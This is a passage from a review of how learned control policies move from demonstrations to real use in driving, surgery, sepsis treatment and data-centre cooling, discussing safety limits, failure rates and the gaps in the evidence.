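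| HiL-SERL with UniIntervene | Stalled progress, or the operator | Operator controlled 14.6% of steps; 88% success | No |
| Asking for help | An unfamiliar situation | Theoretical limits on risk and questions | No |
| FARL | Predicted failure | 73.1% fewer failures on a real arm | Yes |
| SafeExplorer | Leaving a safe region | 21 to 255 times fewer falls in simulation | Yes |

### Improving on the demonstrations

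Once a policy can act under these limits, it can improve from the results of its own actions. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential early method. It starts with recorded states, actions and rewards, and trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. It also pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for all other actions by a set margin. Otherwise, the network could give a high estimate to an action no expert tried, because the recordings contain no results to correct it. The system then practises, training on both its own experience and the demonstrations.

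*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) limits which part of the task the learner explores. An existing policy, perhaps one cloned from recordings, controls the beginning of each attempt and the learner does the rest. In a task of 100 steps, the learner might start with only the last ten and take over earlier as it improves. This reduces the number of exploratory steps but not necessarily the danger, because the last ten steps may be the riskiest, as when a drone lands.

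In *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tried a more cautious method on a real surgical robot tying a knot on a practice model. One arm followed a fixed program, while the other learned to wrap the thread around it. They started with 100 slow demonstrations from a hand-written controller and limited each movement to 1 cm.

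SAVED also maintains a safe set, which contains the states from demonstrations and from its own successful attempts. It chooses each movement as follows:

1. It generates many possible sequences of ten movements and simulates each one several times with a learned model.
2. It discards a sequence if more than 20% of the simulations break a limit set by the researchers. For the knot, the arm had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths.
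3. It discards a sequence if any simulation ends too far from the safe set.
4. It carries out the first movement of the best remaining sequence, then plans again.

The robot may therefore leave the safe set, as long as it has a plan for getting back. SAVED checks the plan before the robot moves, which is an improvement on an emergency stop that acts only after the robot has left the set. Each success also enlarges the set, so the robot can gradually find a faster way to tie the knot. But the check depends on the accuracy of the learned model, and a 20% predicted chance of breaking a limit would be far too high near a real artery.

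SAVED tied the knot in more than 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour. After training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts and needed about 22 steps on average, compared with 34 in the demonstrations. Twenty successes in 20 attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the arm broke the 1 cm limit, which it did occasionally during training. This is a closer measure of harm than the success rate, although leaving a narrow path doesn't necessarily damage anything. Both measures are needed because one comparison method rarely broke the limit but almost never tied the knot, while another nearly always broke the limit and never tied it.

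The experiment was also simpler than surgery. SAVED assumes that every attempt starts in nearly the same position and has the same goal, and its tests used at most 16 numbers to describe the state. In surgery, tissue moves, and it differs from one operation to the next.

### Learning from corrections and failures

When a person takes over, the system can learn both from the correction and from the fact that it was needed. RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++*, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The policy learns to avoid situations that make people step in, so the person's actions don't have to be very good.

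This still requires people to step in at roughly the right times. If they react late or inconsistently, the same situation may bring a penalty in one attempt and none in the next. *GAINS* handles this by learning the range of possible results for each action and favouring actions that look good even on a pessimistic estimate. Its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's across four simulated and two real tasks. *Q-OIL* treats human corrections as suggestions, not as the right answer, which makes sense when almost half of some people's corrections are no better than the robot's own choice.

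Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, removed the human corrections. A failed attempt shows what went wrong but not which action would have worked, so they used videos of people to help provide that information. Their method raised the average success rate from 40% to 81% on seven real tasks with two robots.

A policy, a world model and a value model, which estimates progress towards success, were first trained on about a million samples of human video. The robot then made about 400 attempts at simple interactions without an operator, so that the world and value models could learn how its body differs from a person's. A motion planner moved the gripper to each object while avoiding collisions. For each task, the policy then learned from 25 demonstrations by an operator, followed by two rounds of 20 attempts on its own. People reset the scene and marked each attempt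 as a success or failure, but didn't show the robot what it should have done.

After each round, the system looked for better actions at the points where it had failed:

1. It found a similar state from a successful attempt.
2. It generated several possible actions, guided by both the successful state and the current one.
3. The world model predicted the result of each action, and the value model scored the predictions.
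4. The system added the best action to its training data as a correction.

On five of the tasks, average success rose from 41.3% to 76% after one round and 85.3% after two. Training on the same attempts without the corrections gave only 62.7%. The researchers returned the robot to 30 failed states and tried some of the suggested actions. The highest-ranked action led to success in 19 cases and the lowest-ranked in only one, so the models were fairly good at ranking useful corrections above useless ones.

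The human videos helped. When Chen and colleagues left them out but kept the later robot training, the final success rate was 52%. Replacing them with the same amount of robot data from Droid gave 61.3%. This is more direct evidence for the value of human video than most of the earlier comparisons provided, although the two data sets also differed in camera angles and tasks.

However, the method requires the robot to fail. About 27% of the 400 initial attempts failed. At the success rates above, about 59 of the 100 first-round attempts on the five tasks would fail, and about 24 of the 100 in the second round. Those failures are acceptable when the robot is picking up socks or tidying a table, but a surgical robot would need to collect them in simulation or on practice models.

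Chen and colleagues did not count harm, but they examined 37 failures to see whether the robot could still have completed the task. In eight, the scene had changed too much. The system's checks rejected most of the suggested corrections for these eight failures, but 18% of the recorded moments from them still ended up in the training data, where they made up about 7% of all corrections. The system sometimes learned a "correction" for a situation that no action could repair. In a dangerous task, a person should mark irreversible failures before training, so that the policy learns to avoid the actions that led to them.

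## Driving, surgery, patient treatment and industrial cooling

Researchers have tested most of the methods above only on robot arms or in simulators, but in four fields they have gone further. In driving and data-centre cooling, systems with learned parts have controlled real equipment for thousands of hours. In surgery, a policy learned from recordings has operated on live rabbits for about a minute in total. Researchers have trained policies for treating sepsis on data from thousands of hospital stays, but have evaluated them on old records.

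### Driving: adding mistakes to good recordings

A car that steered at random in traffic could kill someone within minutes, but good driving is easy to record. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy at the driverless-car company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous human driving. They found that even 30 million recorded examples were not enough for behaviour cloning. The cloned policy coped with stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes, but it got stuck behind parked cars or drove into them.

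A separate perception system draws the street from above, with other road users as boxes. The policy uses this drawing instead of camera images to predict the car's positions over the next two seconds, and another program works out the steering and braking. Predicting positions avoids the problem of missing actions, because the recordings already contain the positions the policy has to imitate.

The drawings also made the recordings easy to edit. Bansal and colleagues used them to create artificial mistakes:

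1. They took a recorded stretch of driving and moved the car at its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turning it by up to 60 degrees.
2. They fitted a smooth path through the new position, with the same start and end as before.
3. They discarded paths that curved too sharply for a real car, but kept those that left the road or hit something.
4. They trained on these examples with a tenth of the weight of the real ones, so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

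The drawback is that software, not an expert, supplies the way back to the lane.

The real recordings contained no collisions, so the researchers added penalties for predicted positions that overlapped another object or lay off the road. They switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples and trained on those using only penalties like these and some related predictions. They also hid the car's past positions in half the examples, because the policy could otherwise learn to stop at a stop sign only when it was already slowing down, a case of causal confusion.

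They then tested several versions in a simulator, with 20 variations of each difficult scene. The plain clone hit a parked car in about half the variations, and it never recovered when it started off-centre on a curve. The final version hit the parked car in 10% of the variations, and in some of those it had too little time to avoid the car. It always recovered on the curve. But in two variations it came up fast behind a slow car, tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The clone had the lower prediction error on held-out recordings, so choosing a version by that test would have meant choosing the worse driver.

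Finally, the researchers replaced a real self-driving car's usual planning software with the policy. The car stopped at stop signs, made turns and drove for long periods without leaving its path. The researchers support this with videos but give no count of miles, takeovers or near misses. Bansal and colleagues judged the policy not yet fully competitive with conventional planning methods. They expected that merging and other close interactions would need exploration in simulation.

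### Driving: adding rewards in simulation

Waymo and Google researchers tried this four years later. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for going beyond imitation. Dangerous situations are rare in recordings of human driving, and a policy that only imitates gets no explicit signal that collisions are bad.

The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. It showed the car's movements but not the driver's actions, so the researchers used a simple mathematical model of a vehicle to calculate which steering and acceleration would have produced each movement. This inverse dynamics model needs no practice, because engineers already know how a car responds to its controls.

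The policy then learned to maximise a sum of two terms:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the usual expected reward, and the second is the imitation objective of behaviour cloning, weighted by λ. The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other objects and a metre inside the edge of the road, and it falls as the car gets closer to either. For example, a car that passes 40 cm from another vehicle gets −0.6. The imitation term guides the policy where recordings are plentiful, while the reward has the most influence in unfamiliar situations.

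All the trial and error took place in a simulator. The table shows the share of ten-second segments in which the car hit something or left the road, for versions trained on the hardest tenth of the data.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
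| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes it had no advantage over that method, and its car covered less distance. Some of the added safety may therefore come from slower driving. However, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little effect on failures.

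A failure rate of 2.8% per ten seconds is about one failure every six minutes, which would be intolerable on a road. But the simulator exaggerated the problem because the other road users replayed their recorded movements. In 15 of 40 sampled failures by the combined method, a replayed road user ran into the car because it was no longer where the human driver had been.

### Driving: Waymo's record on public roads

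Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national death rate RAND used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. That is too few for a useful comparison, so injury crashes are better evidence. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company's analysis of these miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

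An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also found fewer crashes with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, at 68% fewer per mile in four cities (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), which adds that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

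Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't crashes. Waymo is the only large operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for the others.

This is far more evidence than FDM-1's drive around one block, but it reflects the performance of the whole system, including the sensors, the perception software, the maps, the rules around the policy and the company's choice of where to drive. It does not measure the value of learning from recordings. By 2022, Waymo's research already combined imitation with rewards and simulated practice. To isolate the contribution of the recordings, the company would have to compare otherwise identical cars trained with and without them.

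Crash counts also miss some dangerous behaviour. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Patrol cars blocking a freeway are probably rare in recordings of ordinary driving, which may explain the failure, though it may have had another cause. Waymo responded appropriately for a guarded trial by withdrawing the cars from the conditions where they had failed and keeping them running on city streets.

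### Surgery on organs outside the body

A surgical robot that explored at random could cut an artery and be unable to undo the damage. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a robot entirely on organs removed from pigs. The robot performs the part of a gallbladder operation in which the surgeon clips and cuts two tubes.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports about 17 hours of training recordings from 34 pig tissues. People operated a da Vinci robot, a common surgical machine that a surgeon normally steers with hand controls. The robot logged its arm movements alongside the camera images, so the recordings included every action.

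The project page for *SRT-H* explains that in some demonstrations, operators deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover. These mistakes were harmless because there was no patient. Like FARL's staged failures, the demonstrations gave the policy examples that careful experts rarely provide.

The system has two policies. Every three seconds, a planner takes the latest camera frames and outputs an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". If it detects a mistake, it outputs a correction instead, such as moving the right arm to the right. A second policy turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and recognised whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time.

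Kim and colleagues then tested the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen. It completed all 17 steps on all eight without anyone taking over, although it paused for people to load clips and change tools. ZME Science's *AI powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure. In one case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one.

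Eight successes out of eight are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. The risk of failure also compounds across steps, so a robot that completed each of the 17 steps 99% of the time would finish all of them in only 84% of operations. The robot corrected itself about 48 times in the eight procedures, which is impressive but also means it made many small mistakes. It could recover from these, but it might not be able to recover from a misplaced clip or cut.

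The trials used removed animal organs, which don't bleed or move with breathing. In the comparison with a human surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. That comparison used instruments modified to make the motions of clipping and cutting without damaging the tissue. The trials therefore measured whether the robot completed its task and did not show whether a patient would have survived the operation.

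### Surgery on live rabbits

A policy learned from surgeons' movements has since operated on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained two robot arms to remove a rabbit's appendix. Their recordings came from ordinary hand-held instruments. Surgeons used such instruments in about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in an American sample from 2012 to 2019. Video is normally the only record of operations with these instruments.

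Other researchers have tried to recover the missing movements from video, as in *SurgVIL* (2026). Yee and colleagues put the position error of this approach at 6 to 12 mm, and their own attempt was off by about 11 mm. They instead attached small sensors to the instruments, which reduced the depth error to 1.4 mm. When they left out a correction for the sensors' different delays, the depth error rose to 2.7 mm, and the robot lifted the appendix in only 19% of simulated attempts, down from 81%.

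The researchers also hid the current position of each instrument's jaws from the policy, which would otherwise have learned to keep closing jaws that were already closed.

Researchers compared 31 designs in a simulator before choosing one. Choosing by prediction error would have favoured more dangerous designs. As they retrained more of the vision network, the error on held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry point in the body wall rose from 6% to 69%. The chosen design then ran for about 18 minutes on a rabbit cadaver without straining dangerously against the entry point.

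For the live trials, the researchers retrained the policy on 849 demonstrations (135 minutes) from four live rabbits. Surgeons rehearsed most of the cuts without electric current and divided the appendix only in the last recording from each animal. The recordings therefore contain at most four real cuts, although cutting is the irreversible step.

The researchers let the policy operate on four other rabbits under these limits:

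- A surgeon placed the instruments, told the policy which phase of the operation it was in, and could take over at any moment.
- The policy could switch on the cutting current only if the instrument's jaws were closed, it had made two requests in a row and an operator had enabled the current.
- The system would stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point.

The policy completed three of the four operations. In the fourth, the arm was badly positioned at the start, so the safety software stopped it before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The largest deviation under the policy's control was 0.84 mm. All four animals survived a week of observation without visible abnormalities.

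Unlike most of the studies in earlier sections, this one measured something close to harm. But the policy controlled the arms for a total of only 66 seconds, and three successes in three completed runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. A strict support-set rule would have stopped two of those runs, because they began with some measurements outside the range of the demonstrations. The surgeon's help was also essential, because the software meant to recognise the phase of the operation agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time.

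In other recent work on live animals, robots did less on their own. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that learned from experts how to aim the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from pigs. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* describes robots that surgeons controlled remotely. Most commercial surgical robots in hospitals still have no autonomy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

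### Patient treatment: learning from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat it with fluids, given through a drip, and with vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs. Trying random doses would be unethical, but hospitals already have records of the doses doctors chose and which patients survived.

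Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used such records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. Their system, the AI Clinician, learned from a database of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions:

1. It divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements to assign the patient to one of 750 states at each step.
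2. It sorted the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. It counted how often each action led from one state to another.
4. It used these counts to calculate which action gave the best expected result, with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise.

The AI Clinician uses offline reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The researchers built 500 versions and chose the one with the highest conservative estimate of performance from importance sampling. They then tested it on about 79,000 admissions in a second database. Patients were most likely to survive when their doctors gave the doses that the AI Clinician would have recommended.

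That sounds convincing, but it doesn't prove that the recommended doses saved anyone. Doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records omit, such as a patient's colour or how hard he is struggling to breathe. Suppose that 200 patients have identical records but half of them look worse at the bedside. A high dose raises everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage points, and doctors give it mostly to the patients who look worse:

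| Patients | Survived with high dose | Survived with low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Look worse | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Look better | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All, as the records show them | 66 of 100 (66%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

The high dose helps both groups but appears harmful in the records, an effect called *confounding*. A policy learned from these records would give everyone the low dose, and 65% of patients would survive, compared with 75% on the high dose. Importance sampling would not reveal the error, because it would use the same incomplete records and estimate survival at 74% for the low dose and 66% for the high dose. A larger database would not reveal it either, nor would a second one from hospitals where doctors reason the same way.

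*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), co-written by some of the AI Clinician's developers, advises researchers to ask whether the algorithm has all the information that influenced the doctors. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had described a related failure in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Policies trained on sepsis records often recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithms rated very little treatment, which doctors had almost never tried, as the better option.

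Treating hospital records as expert demonstrations is misleading. A driver who reaches the end of a street without a collision has shown one good way to do it, but a doctor's dose shows only what one person chose under pressure, with the staff and information available at the time. The patient might have done better or worse with a different dose. Copying doctors would at best reproduce ordinary practice. Improving on it requires estimating how patients would have fared under treatments they never received.

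Later work has asked narrower questions, such as when to add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who are already receiving another vasopressor. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy for this decision on the records of 3,608 patients and tested it on those of more than 10,000 others. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, and it would have started earlier. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower for patients whose treatment matched the policy.

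A single decision about when to start a drug is much easier to check than a choice among 25 dose combinations every four hours. But the result could still come from unrecorded differences between patients, and a policy that departs so far from normal practice is hard to evaluate from old logs. A randomised trial could settle the question, because chance, rather than doctors' unrecorded impressions, would decide which patients receive vasopressin early. Such a trial is a form of exploration, but researchers can confine it to treatments that doctors already consider acceptable.

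A learned treatment policy has been tested on patients with diabetes, where its effects are easier to measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on hospital records to recommend insulin doses. After simulations and a blinded review by doctors, they tried it on 16 hospital patients. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial was prospective but had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from hospital meals and closer attention. It was also far too small to reveal a rare, dangerous overdose.

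### Industrial cooling: learning from operating logs

A bad setting in a data centre's cooling system can make the servers overheat and shut down, which is expensive, but temperatures usually change slowly enough for a conventional controller to take over. Exploration is therefore much less dangerous here than in a hospital. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) showed in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* that a system could learn to regulate temperatures on a large server floor safely after only a few hours of limited exploration.

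Operators may still prefer to start from the logs they already have. Zhan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The logs contain the cooling units' settings and the temperatures that followed, so no actions are missing. Like the doctors' doses, the settings weren't necessarily good. But the sensors record most of what an automatic controller responds to, so unrecorded reasons for a setting are a smaller problem than in medicine.

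The main difficulty is that a well-run data centre rarely changes its settings much, so its logs contain few examples of other settings. Zhan and colleagues dealt with this by building known physical regularities into their model of the server room. They then trained the policy offline to save energy while keeping temperatures within limits, and used it to control air-cooling units in a working data centre.

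The trials lasted about 2,000 hours in total. Zhan and colleagues reported no violations of the safety or operating limits, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) puts the savings on cooling at 14–21%. If cooling uses 35% of a data centre's electricity, the total electricity bill would fall by about 5–7%.

If each hour were an independent trial, 2,000 hours without a violation would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of more than about one violation every 28 days. A data centre running all year could still have about 13 violations. The hours aren't independent, since operators can learn little about a heatwave from a mild month. But a brief violation of a temperature limit need not damage anything, so 2,000 hours without one is fairly strong evidence for cautious use.

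*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* mentions Google's 2016 claim that a neural network's recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, and notes criticism that the claim had not been peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes later, better documented live experiments by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. The learned controller was trained partly on existing data and had to satisfy operating constraints. It saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other.

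Such trials remain uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It also finds that researchers seldom relate a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves.

### Steps completed in each field

The table compares the four cases by the steps from the archive to real operation.

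| Step | Driving | Surgery | Patient treatment | Industrial cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of exploration | Death or injury | Death or injury | Death or injury | Mostly equipment and lost service |
| Learning from recordings | Done, with actions calculated from the car's movements | Done, with logged instrument movements | Done, but the records omit some reasons for treatment | Done, with logged settings |
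| Looking for faults | Artificial mistakes and difficult scenes | Staged mistakes and a comparison of 31 designs | Critics found serious faults in sepsis policies | Physical rules to make up for narrow logs |
| Testing before acting | Simulator | Simulator, removed organs and a cadaver | Old records for sepsis; simulation and doctors' review for insulin | Offline evaluation remains a difficulty |
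| First real trials | Done, now a public service | Three operations on live rabbits | 16 patients for insulin; none in the sepsis studies | About 2,000 hours in a working data centre |
| Harm measured | Crashes and injuries | Survival for a week and instrument deviation | Deaths in old records; blood sugar in the insulin trial | Violations of operating limits |
| Missing evidence | How much the recordings contribute to safety | Longer trials, bleeding and human patients | Randomised trials | Longer trials at more sites and in extreme weather |
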